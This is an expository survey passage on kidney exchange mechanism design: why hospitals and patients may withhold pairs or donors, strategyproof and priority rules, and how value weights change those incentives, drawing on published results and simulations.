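International exchanges can do worse, because a country may allow longer cycles at home than across its borders. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) shows that no individually rational rule can then guarantee more than 1/c of the largest possible number of transplants, where c is the maximum length of a cross-border cycle. It also proves that no rule that always selects an exchange when one is possible can be strategyproof in this setting.

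Such losses require an unlucky arrangement of pairs and hardly appear in realistic pools. Ashlagi and Roth drew patients and donors at random, using American blood-type frequencies and a realistic spread of antibody levels, and gave each hospital between 8 and 14 incompatible pairs. With 20 hospitals and cycles of up to three pairs, the largest total averaged 144.35 transplants and the largest individually rational total 144.09. The difference was less than one transplant at every pool size they tried, from 2 to 22 hospitals.

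Because of their blood types, only underdemanded pairs compete for a match in a large pool, so a hospital needs a guarantee only for them. The clearinghouse can list the underdemanded pairs that each hospital could match internally, then add others until the list has one O-A pair for each A-O pair in the pool, one O-B pair for each B-O pair, and so on. Ashlagi and Roth proved that in almost every large pool, the clearinghouse can match every pair on such a list.

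The main loss comes from AB-O pairs. To maximize transplants, the clearinghouse puts each of them in a three-way cycle with an O-A pair and an A-AB pair, and leaves every O-AB pair unmatched. But a hospital with both an AB-O pair and an O-AB pair may be able to swap them internally. If the clearinghouse respects that option, it arranges one fewer transplant, as in the earlier AB-O pool. AB-O pairs make up only about 1 percent of the pool, so the total falls by about 1 percent at most. Ashlagi and Roth found this loss hard to regret, since the O-AB patients would otherwise have had no chance of a match.

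The proof assumes that no hospital is too large. A very large hospital could match so many of its own underdemanded pairs that the guarantees would exceed the supply of matching overdemanded pairs. Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, the published version of their 2011 paper, found by simulation that the size limit is at least 70 pairs per hospital. At the time, no hospital had enrolled more than 10 pairs in a month with either of two large American exchanges. The model also treats most pairs as fairly easy to connect, which is a more serious limitation. Real pools contain many patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor, and Ashlagi and Roth acknowledged that their large-pool results describe such pools poorly.

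### Why a larger pool does not remove the incentive

In the seven-pair example, a hospital has to know a lot about the other hospital's pairs to be sure that hiding its own will benefit it. But under a rule that picks at random among the largest allocations, the incentive to hide pairs remains even in a pool of hundreds, where no hospital can predict the allocation.

Ashlagi and Roth consider a hospital with one O-B pair and one B-O pair that can swap with each other. If the hospital keeps them, it performs two transplants. If it reports them, the B-O pair is almost certain to be matched, because O donors are in such demand. But the O-B pair must compete with all the other O-B pairs for a few O kidneys. Let q be the probability that it goes unmatched. The hospital then expects

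$$1 + (1 - q) = 2 - q$$

transplants from reporting, compared with 2 from withholding.

Adding more hospitals doesn't make q smaller, because the numbers of O-B and B-O pairs grow in proportion. There are about nine O-B pairs for every B-O pair, the same ratio as for O-A and A-O pairs, so q is close to 0.9. The hospital expects about 1.1 transplants if it reports and 2 if it withholds. It can work this out without any information about other hospitals, as long as it knows that O kidneys are scarce. Full reporting is therefore an ε-Bayes-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least about 0.9 of a transplant, however large the pool.

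A guarantee of individual rationality would solve this hospital's problem, since it would get two transplants whether or not it withheld pairs, but other hospitals would still gain by withholding. Ashlagi and Roth tested such a guarantee with a rule that picks one largest internal allocation for each hospital and promises to match all the pairs in it.

Suppose a hospital has one A-O pair, one O-A pair and two A-A pairs. Its largest internal allocation is a three-way cycle of the A-O pair and the two A-A pairs, but the A-O and O-A pairs could also swap with each other. If the hospital reports all four pairs, the rule guarantees matches for the three in the cycle, and the O-A pair has a small chance p of a match, so the hospital expects 3 + p transplants. If it instead swaps the A-O and O-A pairs internally and reports only the A-A pairs, which are easy to match in a large pool, it can expect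 almost four transplants.

The rule promised places to pairs that hardly needed them. An obvious repair is to reserve the guarantees for as many underdemanded pairs as each hospital could match internally. This stops the hospital above from gaining, but it leaves a reason to hide a single pair. Consider a hospital with one A-O pair and two O-A pairs, where the A-O pair can swap with either of the others. If it reports all three, it is guaranteed two transplants and has a chance p of a third, for an expected total of 2 + p. If it hides the A-O pair, each O-A pair has a chance p of being matched by the clearinghouse. When exactly one of them is, the hospital swaps the other with the A-O pair and ends up with three transplants. Otherwise it has two. Its expected total is

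$$2 + 2p(1-p),$$

which is greater than 2 + p whenever p is between 0 and one half. If p is 0.1, hiding yields 2.18 transplants and reporting yields 2.10. The gain is small, but the hospital gets it by holding back an O donor, the kind of donor the pool needs most. Ashlagi and Roth went on to design a rule that rewards hospitals for reporting such pairs.

### What withholding costs in simulations

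Finding the best set of pairs to hide can be very hard. Barkel and colleagues report that a computer can do it quickly if all swaps are two-way. Once three-way cycles are allowed, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than the clearing problem itself. But a hospital doesn't need the best strategy. It can keep the largest set of pairs it can match internally and report the rest.

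Ashlagi and colleagues counted how often this strategy would help one particular hospital if the clearinghouse always picked a largest set of two-way swaps. They generated 400 random pools for each combination of hospital size and number of hospitals. The table gives some of their results.

| Number of hospitals | Pairs at each hospital | Share of pools in which the hospital gains |
|---|---|---|
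| 2 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 24% |
| 30 | 10 | 32% |
| 4 | 20 | 40% |
| 4 | 50 | 73% |
| 4 | 100 | 95% |

With 10 pairs at each hospital, withholding benefits a hospital more often as more hospitals join. It benefits larger hospitals much more often, as they have more internal swaps to keep. Larger hospitals also gain less from the exchange relative to their size. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Design and analysis of multi-hospital kidney exchange mechanisms using random graphs*, found that the expected benefit of pooling grows with the square root of the number of pairs at each hospital, so if every hospital becomes four times as large, the benefit only doubles.

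These percentages show how often a hospital gains but not how much. Ashlagi and Roth found that, with cycles of up to three pairs, a hospital performs more transplants on average by withholding than by reporting fully when all the others report fully, and that its advantage is greater when the others withhold too. Withholding can therefore encourage more withholding, because hospitals gain less from submitting their easy pairs to the shared pool when others keep theirs.

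Some of these internal swaps don't reduce the total number of transplants. If a hospital swaps a B-O pair with an O-B pair internally, one O-B patient gets a kidney, just as one would have through the clearinghouse. The loss comes from internal swaps that waste a scarce donor. Suppose a hospital swaps an A-O pair with an A-A pair, which yields two transplants. In a large pool, the A-O pair could have swapped with an O-A pair and the A-A pair with another A-A pair, for a total of four.

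Ashlagi and Roth simulated the combined effect of every hospital withholding its largest internal allocation. The totals below include both internal and clearinghouse exchanges, with cycles of up to three pairs.

| Hospitals | Full reporting, largest total | Full reporting, individually rational | All hospitals withhold | Loss from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 81.83 | 81.43 | 70.15 | 14.3% |
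| 16 | 109.41 | 109.01 | 96.57 | 11.7% |
| 20 | 144.35 | 144.09 | 132.32 | 8.3% |

Ashlagi and Roth put the loss of transplants from withholding at about 10 percent. The loss was close to 8 percent with two-way swaps alone. With 20 hospitals, withholding reduces the total by about 12 transplants, while guaranteeing individual rationality reduces it by about a quarter of one. A clearinghouse that omits this guarantee to save a fraction of a transplant risks losing far more if hospitals respond by withholding their easy-to-match pairs.

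The percentage loss may not shrink as quickly with pool size as the table suggests. In the revised simulations in Ashlagi and Roth's 2014 version, where hospitals had 10 pairs on average, the loss was 14.6 percent with 10 hospitals (44.79 transplants instead of 52.44) and 13.4 percent with 16 (76.89 instead of 88.81).

These figures measure one simple pattern of behavior and do not predict what hospitals will do. Ashlagi and colleagues point out that universal withholding is not an equilibrium, because some hospitals would do better with a different strategy if all the others withheld. In the seven-pair example, if hospital B hides v2 and v3, hospital A gets three transplants by reporting everything and only two by hiding v5 and v6. Real hospitals might therefore withhold less than the simulations assume, or more selectively, as the hospital with the single A-O pair does.

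## When weights leave a single participant no reason to hide options

In the seven-pair example, a hospital gains by withholding because it can arrange a swap between two of its own pairs. A patient who joins an exchange alone can't do this. Suppose each of the seven pairs decides for itself what to report, and the clearinghouse leaves out v3. The patient in v3 could refuse in advance to swap with v2 or with v4, but that would only remove ways of getting a kidney. If the clearinghouse breaks ties consistently, v3 stays unmatched whatever its patient hides.

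The same holds in any pool and under almost any value weights, as long as patients care only about whether they get a kidney. If they also care which kidney they get, weights can give even a single patient a reason to hide options.

### Patients who only want a match

A single participant is a patient with one or more willing donors. The patient can leave a donor off the form or declare some compatible kidneys unacceptable, but can't invent a compatibility, because a laboratory tests for it. In *Pairwise kidney exchange*, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005) also assumed that patients are indifferent among compatible kidneys. They took this view from the American surgeons who were setting up a New England exchange with them. In the United States, compatible kidneys from living donors survived about equally well however closely the tissue types matched, although a European school of thought held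 that a closer match helps.

Dughmi and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful Assignment without Money*, give a short proof for assigning jobs to machines, and it carries over directly to kidney exchange. Let F be the set of allocations that full reports make possible. The clearinghouse gives every allocation a fixed score, ranks equal scores in an order set beforehand, and selects the top allocation, M. Suppose M leaves out patient i. If i hides a donor or a compatibility, F shrinks to a smaller set F′. M is still in F′, because it used none of i's links. It also still ranks first, because every other allocation in F′ was already in F, where M came out ahead. In symbols,

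$$M = \text{top}(F) \ \text{ and } \ M \in F' \subseteq F \;\Longrightarrow\; M = \text{top}(F').$$

The clearinghouse selects M again, and i still has no kidney. A patient who gets a kidney in M already has everything they want. So no patient can gain by hiding anything, whatever the others report.

The argument works whether the weights belong to patients or to individual matches, and whether they break ties or trade off against the number of transplants. Gentry and colleagues note that maximizing the total value of matches is strategyproof if patients are indifferent among acceptable kidneys. Even a grossly unfair weight, which may leave a patient without a kidney, doesn't give that patient a reason to hide a donor.

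The scores have to stay fixed when a patient's report changes. The OPTN points table doesn't meet this condition, because an O patient with an A donor loses points by registering a B donor as well. Suppose such a patient competes for an A-O pair with another O patient who has only an A donor. If she registers both donors, she has 200 points to the other patient's 350 and loses. If she leaves out the B donor, they tie, and a slight advantage elsewhere in the table is enough for her to win. A program would create a similar problem if it gave priority to patients with few acceptable donors but let patients decide which donors to count as acceptable, because they could then earn points by refusing kidneys.

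Ties between equally good allocations also need care. Dughmi and Ghosh describe a quick method for assignment problems. The program finds the largest possible number of matches, then goes through the links in a fixed order and deletes each one whose removal doesn't reduce that number. The remaining links form the chosen allocation. Drawing at random among all the best allocations also gives patients no reason to hide links. Hiding a link can remove only allocations that serve the patient who hides it, so it can't improve that patient's odds.

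Finally, the clearinghouse must find the best allocation. If a solver runs out of time and returns one that is good but not the best, a small change in the reports could lead it to a different answer, and the proof no longer applies. This risk is greater with three-way cycles, which make the problem hard to solve.

### Priority lists for two-way swaps

Roth and colleagues wanted a rule that would look familiar to hospitals used to priority lists for deceased-donor kidneys. Their priority mechanism starts with every possible set of two-way swaps and a ranked list of patients. If any of the sets serve the first patient, the mechanism discards the sets that don't. It then does the same with the remaining sets for the second patient, and so on down the list. It passes over a patient only when serving them would mean dropping someone ranked higher.

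In the seven-pair row, the priority mechanism leaves out whichever of v1, v3, v5 and v7 ranks lowest.

When all swaps are two-way, strict priority doesn't reduce the number of transplants, and neither do any other positive patient weights. Serving a high-priority patient displaces at most one lower-priority patient. Roth and colleagues also show that the mechanism maximizes total value for any patient weights that follow the priority order. The order of the weights therefore determines who gets a kidney, regardless of the gaps between them.

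In two-way exchange, the clearinghouse never has to decide whether a top-ranked and a bottom-ranked patient together outweigh two second-ranked ones, a comparison that could depend on the gaps between scores in the survey-based weights of Freedman and colleagues. If the clearinghouse could serve either combination, it could also serve the top-ranked patient with one of the second-ranked patients, which beats both.

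The incentive result is that a patient does best by accepting every compatible kidney and by registering every available donor, since an extra donor only adds possible swaps. Roth and colleagues also designed a strategyproof lottery that makes patients' chances of a transplant as equal as possible. In the earlier pool with one A-O pair and three O-A pairs, it would give each O patient a one-in-three chance.

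With three-way cycles, following priority can again reduce the number of transplants. In the earlier AB-O pool, the priority mechanism would produce two transplants instead of three if the O-AB patient ranked first. But patients still have no reason to hide options. Hatfield (2005), in *Pairwise kidney exchange*, a comment on the original article, extended this result to three-way exchanges, regional restrictions and much more general rules. The key requirement is that the rule be consistent, meaning that if the set of possible allocations shrinks but still contains the chosen one, the rule must choose it again.

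*Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences* (Tsukamoto, 2026) studies two-way exchange among patients who care only about being matched. It finds that every efficient, strategyproof and individually rational rule closely resembles the priority mechanism, so the designer's main remaining decision is how to rank the patients.

### Patients who care which kidney they get

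Indifference is a strong assumption, because compatible pairs who join an exchange for a closer match care which kidney they get. Dughmi and Ghosh show that it takes little to undo the result. Their example concerns jobs and machines, but we can read it as two patients and two kidneys from non-directed donors.

Patient 1 can use kidney A, worth 1.1 to her, or kidney B, worth 1.0. Patient 2 can use only kidney A, worth 1.0 to him. The clearinghouse knows these values but relies on the patients to say which kidneys they can accept.

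| Patient 1's report | Allocation | Value to patient 1 | Value to patient 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kidneys | 1 gets B, 2 gets A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Only kidney A | 1 gets A | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

If patient 1 reports everything, the clearinghouse gives her kidney B so that it can serve both patients. If she rejects kidney B in advance, it can serve only one of them, and it chooses her because she brings the higher value. She gains 0.1, patient 2 loses his transplant and kidney B goes unused. The proof doesn't cover this case because patient 1 already had a match and hides the link that the original allocation used.

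A strategyproof rule must give up some value to prevent this. Suppose both patients can use either kidney, and each values A at 1.1 and B at 1.0. Serving both yields 2.1, while serving only one yields at most 1.1. A deterministic rule that serves both must give B to one of them, say patient 2.

Now suppose patient 2 reports only kidney A. The rule can't give it to him, or he would have gained by hiding B, so he gets nothing and the total is at most 1.1 when 2.1 was possible. As in the argument about hospitals, the rule must also give nothing to an honest patient who can use only kidney A. The ratio is 2.1/1.1, or about 1.91, and approaches 2 as the two kidneys become closer in value, so no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio better than 2.

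A greedy rule achieves this bound. Before seeing any reports, the clearinghouse lists every possible match in order of value. It then goes down the list, accepting each match that the patient has reported if both the patient and the kidney are still free. Each accepted match blocks at most two matches in the best allocation, neither of them worth more than the accepted match, so the total value is at least half the maximum. A patient who hides a match that the rule would have accepted can at best get one further down the list, which is worth no more.

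In the first example, the greedy rule gives kidney A to patient 1 immediately and leaves patient 2 without a kidney. Patient 1 could have obtained the same outcome under the optimal rule by hiding kidney B. The greedy rule removes the reason to hide, but in this case it doesn't recover the lost transplant.

Randomization might reduce the loss. Dughmi and Ghosh prove that no randomized strategyproof rule can have a ratio below about 1.094, so a ratio far below 2 may still be possible. The worst case in their proof is when the better option is worth about 2.4 times the other.

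Good predictions can help as well. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (2024) describes a deterministic strategyproof rule that uses a possibly wrong prediction of the best assignment. The designer chooses a confidence level γ of at least 1. The rule guarantees a ratio of 1 + 1/γ if the prediction is right and 1 + γ if it is wrong, which the paper proves is the best possible trade-off. With γ = 4, the ratios are 1.25 and 5. A clearinghouse would need to be fairly sure it could predict compatibilities from medical data before relying on such a rule.

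### Values on patients and values on kidneys

In these examples, the same kidney can be worth different amounts to different patients. Auricchio, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Edge Manipulations for the Maximum Vertex-Weighted Bipartite b-matching*, study a simpler problem in which each task has a public value that is the same for everyone. In their example, a manager submits projects for outside evaluation and must name one responsible worker for each, and each worker can take on only a limited number. The manager wants the highest total value, and either the tasks or the workers might hide links between them.

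If the tasks are strategic, each wants only to be assigned, so an unassigned task can't gain by hiding links. The optimal rules that Auricchio and colleagues study are therefore strategyproof. A task can't gain by understating its value either, because a lower value can only make it more likely to be left out. This argument doesn't cover overstating, which their model doesn't allow.

If the workers are strategic instead, one can gain by hiding a task. Suppose two workers have room for one task each. Both can do a task worth 1, and each can also do a separate task worth 0.1. The best total is 1.1, which requires giving one worker the valuable task and the other a minor one. If the worker with the minor task hides it, the only way to reach 1.1 is to give that worker the valuable task, which raises their payoff from 0.1 to 1. Every deterministic optimal rule gives one worker a minor task, so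 none is strategyproof. Auricchio and colleagues prove that a deterministic strategyproof rule can't have a ratio better than 2 here either.

In kidney exchange, a weight's effect on incentives depends on what it measures. A weight for a patient's age or waiting time is like the value of a strategic task. It affects who gets a kidney, but a patient who only wants a kidney can't gain by hiding options. A weight for the quality of a kidney is like the value of a project that workers compete for, so patients may reject worse options to improve their chances of a better one.

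Auricchio and colleagues also studied what happens when a designer keeps an optimal rule and workers can hide links. They looked for Nash equilibria, in which no worker can gain by changing only their own report. Under the two optimal rules they studied, the total value in the worst equilibrium can fall to half the maximum, and no deterministic rule has a better worst case. Their strategyproof rule goes through the tasks from most to least valuable and gives each to the first worker on a fixed list who can do it and has room. Its total always equals that of the optimal rules in their worst equilibrium, so a designer who switches to it gains honest reports but no extra value over that equilibrium.

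Hiding options is also risky for anyone who doesn't know the order in which the rule considers participants. In one example, a flexible worker has room for two tasks and can do any of four, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Two other workers can each do only one task, the 1/2 task for one and the 1/4 task for the other. If the flexible worker reports all four options, they get the two least valuable tasks, worth 3/16. Reporting only the top two raises their payoff to 3/4 if they are first in the order, but gets them nothing if they are last.

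In simulations, how much a worker could gain by hiding links depended on how the rule chose among equally good allocations. Auricchio and colleagues generated 250 random cases for each setting and let every worker take up to three tasks. They compared the first worker's payoff from reporting honestly with the best payoff that worker could get by hiding links. One optimal rule makes the shortest possible chain of reassignments whenever it places a new task. Under this rule, with at least 40 workers and up to 70 tasks, the first worker could gain essentially nothing by hiding links. With 20 workers and 70 tasks, more than they could take on, honesty yielded 87 to 91 percent of the best possible payoff. Under another optimal rule, which may make longer chains, honesty yielded 83 to 93 percent across all settings. An optimal rule that isn't strategyproof may therefore be hard to exploit in practice,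 but less so when capacity is scarce, as it is in kidney exchange.

### Patients with two donors

A patient who is indifferent among kidneys can still care how many relatives have surgery. In the usual model, a patient may register several donors but at most one of them donates. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) lets a patient offer two donors who are both willing to give if the patient receives a kidney. One donor takes part in a cycle and the other can start a short chain, much as a non-directed donor would. In simulations with two-way cycles and chains of one transplant, where a fifth of patients had two donors, the clearinghouse served 58 to 60 percent of patients when it could use both donors and slightly more than 50 percent when it used at most one per patient.

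Caragiannis and colleagues use the same feasibility argument to prove that a patient whom the clearinghouse leaves out still can't gain by hiding a donor. But a patient who does receive a kidney may have a reason to hide one. If one donor is enough to secure the kidney, the patient may prefer to spare the other an operation.

A rule that prevents this can guarantee no more than half the maximum number of transplants, as a pool of four patients shows. Patients 1 and 2 can swap, and each has a second donor who could give to one other patient. Patients 3 and 4 can receive kidneys only from these second donors. A rule that guarantees more than half the maximum must serve at least three of the four patients, so it must use at least one second donor. Suppose that donor belongs to patient 1, who then hides one donor. Three transplants are still possible, so the rule must arrange at least two, and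 this requires patients 1 and 2 to swap. Patient 1 still gets a kidney, but only one of their relatives has surgery instead of two.

So no deterministic rule can both prevent such hiding and guarantee a ratio better than 2. A rule that never uses a patient's second donor achieves a ratio of 2, but it gives up all the benefit of a second donor. The paper's formal definition of truthfulness is stricter, since it requires that a matched patient who hides a donor always lose the match. Read literally, that definition rules out even the rule that never uses second donors, which fails the test in the four-patient pool.

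Caragiannis and colleagues propose that, before each run, the clearinghouse hold a lottery that may cancel it. With n patients and m donors, the probability of cancellation is (2n − m)ε, where ε is a small positive number below 1/(2n). Each hidden donor raises this probability by ε, so hiding a donor always lowers a patient's chance of a transplant. If ε is close to zero, the expected number of transplants is close to the maximum.

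This works in theory, but the penalty is tiny. With 200 patients, hiding a donor lowers a patient's chance of a transplant by less than a quarter of a percentage point. A patient who cares more about sparing a relative surgery would hide the donor anyway. A larger penalty would mean canceling more transplants for everyone, including patients who reported honestly.

### Where the guarantee stops

Families may have reasons to hold back a donor. Roth and colleagues give the example of a family that wants to rule out a parent before a sibling donates. The family might register only the parent at first, even though adding the sibling would improve the patient's chances. A donor might also be unwilling to give to certain patients. These reasons remain under the priority mechanism, which adds no new ones.

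The proof covers a single round, while real exchanges run repeatedly. Repetition gives patients no reason to hide options if they care only about getting a kidney as soon as possible and others don't react to what they hide. Hiding options changes no allocation before the round in which an honest patient would have been matched, so it can't produce an earlier match. But a patient who can wait for the next round may turn down an acceptable kidney today in the hope of a better one next month. Roth and colleagues assume that patients can refuse kidneys in advance but can't back out of an agreed exchange without a heavy penalty, such as very low priority in later rounds.

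Failed matches, which were the norm in the US national pilot, further weaken the assumption of indifference. If a patient has two possible swaps, one with an 80 percent chance of going ahead and the other with a 40 percent chance, the patient will care which one the clearinghouse selects, even if the kidneys are equally good. The two swaps are like kidneys A and B, and the patient may gain by refusing the less reliable one.

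The proof also assumes that patients can only hide facts. It does not cover a false age or diagnosis, which can change the scores themselves.

Finally, the guarantee covers only a patient acting alone, and one patient can still help another by refusing a kidney. In an example from Auricchio and colleagues, with patients in place of tasks, three patients have weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. The first can use either of two kidneys, the second can use only kidney B and the third only kidney A. The clearinghouse gives A to the first patient and B to the second, for a total of 1.9. If the first patient refuses A, the best remaining allocation gives B to the first patient and A to the third, for a total of 1.1. The first patient loses nothing, the third gains a transplant and the second loses one. Two strangers would have to arrange this, but a hospital that treats both the first and the third patient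 could do it alone.

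## What value weights add to a hospital's reasons to withhold

Under fixed scores, a patient who only wants a kidney gains nothing by hiding options, but a hospital can gain by hiding two pairs and swapping them itself. Ashlagi and Roth noted in 2011 that a clearinghouse maximizing a weighted number of transplants may serve only one of two pairs that a hospital could have swapped on its own. They then analyzed equal weights, as has most later work. The examples and calculations below extend their remark. Except where a paper is named, they are derived from the model's definitions and are not published results.

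### Three pairs and one tie

Suppose a pool has three pairs in a row. Hospital A owns a1 and a2, and hospital B owns b1.

```
b1 --- a1 --- a2
B      A      A
```

Pair a1 could be an A patient with an O donor, and the other two could be O patients with A donors. Freedman and colleagues use a pool with the same structure to explain ties, but they don't assign the pairs to hospitals.

Both possible swaps involve a1, so only one can take place, and either one yields two transplants. Hospital A can arrange two transplants alone, so only the a1-a2 swap is individually rational. With equal weights, the clearinghouse can choose that swap, and hospital A then has no reason to withhold anything. If the clearinghouse instead chose at random, hospital A would expect 1.5 transplants and would do better by withholding.

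Now suppose b1 has the top survey score of 1.000 and a2 has the bottom score of 0.003. The a1 patient's score doesn't matter, because a1 gets a kidney either way. With the weights breaking ties, the clearinghouse must choose b1-a1, and hospital A gets one transplant. If hospital A hides a1, the clearinghouse sees only b1 and a2, which can't swap. Hospital A then swaps a1 with a2 itself and gets two transplants. The total is still two, but the b1 patient, whom the weights were meant to favor, doesn't get a kidney.

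A score of 0.999 for a2 would have had the same effect as 0.003. If a2 had scored higher than b1, the clearinghouse would have chosen a1-a2 and hospital A could have reported both pairs safely. With weights, a hospital therefore gains a reason to withhold when its own patient ranks low and loses one when its patient ranks high.

With two-way swaps, a hospital can lose at most half of the transplants it could arrange alone. The clearinghouse must serve at least one of the two pairs in each swap the hospital could arrange internally, because otherwise it could add that swap and increase the total. Hospital A's loss is therefore the largest possible in proportion to its size.

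### What the clearinghouse does with a tie

The earlier result that two-way exchange can be individually rational without losing any transplants depends on many allocations being tied for the largest. The clearinghouse starts from the hospitals' internal swaps and reaches one of these tied allocations, chosen according to which hospital each pair belongs to.

With tie-breaking weights, patients' scores determine that choice instead. If no two patients have the same score, exactly one of the largest possible sets of patients has the highest total value. The clearinghouse can still vary who swaps with whom, but not who gets a kidney. It is then a matter of luck whether each hospital gets as many transplants as it could arrange alone.

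With only eight profiles, many patients tie, and the clearinghouse can consider which hospital each patient belongs to when it chooses among them. Merging profiles into fewer ranks reduces the incentive to misreport, and it also creates more ties, which give the clearinghouse more freedom to protect hospitals.

A lottery can also break these ties. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) shows how to draw at random among the largest or highest-value allocations so that patients' chances are as equal as possible. In the three-pair pool with equal weights, such a lottery would give b1 and a2 a 50% chance each. That is fair to the two patients, but it leaves hospital A with 1.5 expected transplants and a reason to withhold.

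### How a patient's score changes the temptation

In a large pool, a hospital with one O-B pair and one B-O pair gains q transplants on average by withholding them, where q is the chance that the O-B pair would otherwise go unmatched. This chance is the same for every O-B pair under equal weights, but depends on the patient's score s under tie-breaking weights.

Let f be the share of O-B patients who can get an O kidney, H(s) the share with a higher score than s, and e(s) the share with exactly that score. The clearinghouse serves the highest scores first and draws lots among equals, so

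$$q(s) = 1 - \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{f - H(s)}{e(s)}\right\}\right\}.$$

There are about nine O-B pairs for every B-O pair, so f is about 1/9. If the eight survey profiles are equally common, each covers 1/8 of the patients. This is more than 1/9, so patients with the top profile alone could use up all the O kidneys.

| O-B patient | Chance of a kidney if reported | Hospital's expected transplants if it reports | Gain from withholding |
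|---|---|---|---|
| Any profile, equal weights | 1/9 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Top profile, tie-breaking weights | 8/9 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| Any other profile, tie-breaking weights | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average gain from withholding is 0.89 with or without weights, because weights don't add any O kidneys. Weights shift the incentive to withhold from hospitals with high-scored patients to other hospitals. For example, a hospital that mostly treats older patients would have more reason to keep its O donors if the scores favored the young.

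Whether the scores lead more hospitals to withhold depends on how much a hospital must gain before it will arrange an internal swap. If any gain above half a transplant is enough, all hospitals would withhold under equal weights and seven in eight would under the scores. If the gain must exceed 0.9 of a transplant, none would withhold under equal weights, but seven in eight still would under the scores.

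These figures describe a single round with a sharp cutoff. The simulations by Freedman and colleagues covered many rounds and produced a much smaller gap between profiles, so the incentive to withhold should vary less in practice than the table suggests.

Withholding also reduces the weights' effect on who gets a kidney. Suppose hospitals internally swap a share h of all B-O pairs, each with an O-B pair whose patient has a random profile. The number of transplants doesn't change, but the share of O kidneys that goes to top-profile patients falls from 1 to 1 − 7h/8. If h is 40 percent, 35 percent of these kidneys go to patients with lower scores.

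### Which objective comes first

A designer has to decide how value ranks against the number of transplants and against what hospitals could do alone. The table compares three choices, using the three-pair pool with the high score on b1.

| Order of objectives | Patient served along with a1 | What it can sacrifice | Does withholding still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transplants, then value | b1 | Individual rationality | Yes |
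| Number of transplants, then individual rationality, then value | a2 | Priority for high-scored patients | Not in this pool, but in others |
| Value traded off against number | b1 | Transplants and individual rationality | Yes |

The first order, which Freedman and colleagues use, can leave a hospital with fewer transplants than it would have outside the exchange. Trading value against number gives the same result as long as all swaps are two-way and the weights belong to patients. With longer cycles, a hospital can lose more than half of the transplants it could arrange alone. In the earlier pool of AB-O, O-A, A-AB and O-AB pairs, a hospital that has the first three can arrange a three-way cycle by itself. But if the O-AB patient, at another hospital, has antibodies against 98 percent of donors, the OPTN points give the swap between AB-O and O-AB more weight than the cycle, and the first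 hospital gets one transplant instead of three. If it withholds its pairs, the total rises from two transplants to three, but the hard-to-match patient loses a rare chance at a transplant.

Chang and colleagues prove that if a patient belongs to some two-way or three-way cycle, the clearinghouse can always serve that patient with at most three fewer transplants than the maximum. In the worst case, it breaks up two three-way cycles to create a new one, losing six transplants and gaining three. If only two-way swaps are allowed, it can serve the patient without reducing the total.

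Putting individual rationality ahead of value solves hospital A's problem in the three-pair pool but leaves b1 worse off. With three-way cycles, the designer may also have to put individual rationality ahead of the number of transplants, though this loses few transplants in realistic pools. Ashlagi and Roth point out that if a regulator could make hospitals report either all of their pairs or none, the designer would mainly need to ensure individual rationality.

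Without such a regulator, hospitals can still gain by hiding some of their pairs, and scores can make the gain much larger. Return to the hospital that gained less than a tenth of a transplant by hiding its only O donor, this time with one B-O pair that can swap with either of two O-B pairs. Suppose one O-B patient has the top profile and the other a lower one. If the hospital reports all three pairs, it gets the two transplants it could arrange alone, and the lower-scored patient has no chance of a third. If it hides the B-O pair, its top-profile patient has up to an 8/9 chance of an O kidney from elsewhere. When that happens, the hospital can serve the lower-scored patient internally and gets three transplants. Otherwise it still gets two. Its expected total is as high as 2.89, a gain of 0.89. (The true figure is somewhat lower, because guarantees to other hospitals use up some O kidneys.)

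Some programs compromise by giving extra points to internal exchanges. Ashlagi and Roth argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because it neither guarantees a hospital the exchanges it could carry out itself nor ensures that the clearinghouse uses its pairs efficiently. The OPTN's bonus of 75 points per match can be too small. In the three-pair pool it adds 150 points to the a1-a2 swap, but if the b1 patient has antibodies against 98 percent of donors, the b1-a1 swap gains 1,250. A much larger bonus would reduce the number of transplants. Suppose one hospital owns the middle two pairs in a row of four, and each match otherwise earns only the 100 base points. Any bonus above 100 per match would then make the program choose the middle swap, which gives two transplants, over the two outer swaps, which give four.

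### Hospitals with priorities of their own

The analysis so far assumes that hospitals care only about how many of their patients receive transplants, but Ashlagi and Roth don't rule out that a hospital cares which ones do. If it does, it can have a reason to withhold even when no other hospital is involved. Suppose hospital A has patients a1, a2 and a3, and a1 can swap with either of the other two. a2 has the higher score, but the surgeon considers a3 more urgent for a reason the scores leave out. If the hospital hides a2, the clearinghouse chooses a1-a3. The hospital gets two transplants either way, so no guarantee about the number of transplants would prevent this.

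If a hospital shared the clearinghouse's values and valued each of its patients at their survey score s, its gain from withholding the O-B and B-O pairs would be s × q(s) instead of q(s). That gain would be about 0.11 for a top-profile patient, 0.24 for the next profile and 0.003 for the bottom one, so the hospital would have the most to gain for patients who just miss the cutoff and almost nothing to gain for those at the bottom. These figures assume that the hospital treats the scores as amounts of value. If it uses them only to rank patients, with weights running from 0.993 to 1.000, the gain is close to a full transplant for everyone below the top profile.

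Hospitals may also want a guarantee for particular patients. Ashlagi and Roth mention a stricter form of individual rationality, which requires that the patients a hospital could have served on its own all receive kidneys. Adding two pairs to the three-pair pool shows how this differs from the weaker form.

```
b1 --- a1 --- a2        a3 --- b2
B      A      A         A      B
```

Hospital A can arrange two transplants alone, for a1 and a2. If b1 outscores a2, the clearinghouse chooses the swaps b1-a1 and a3-b2. Hospital A gets two transplants, so the allocation is individually rational, but the a2 patient loses a kidney that the hospital could have provided. If the hospital hides a1, it still gets the a3-b2 swap and can do a1-a2 itself, for a total of three transplants.

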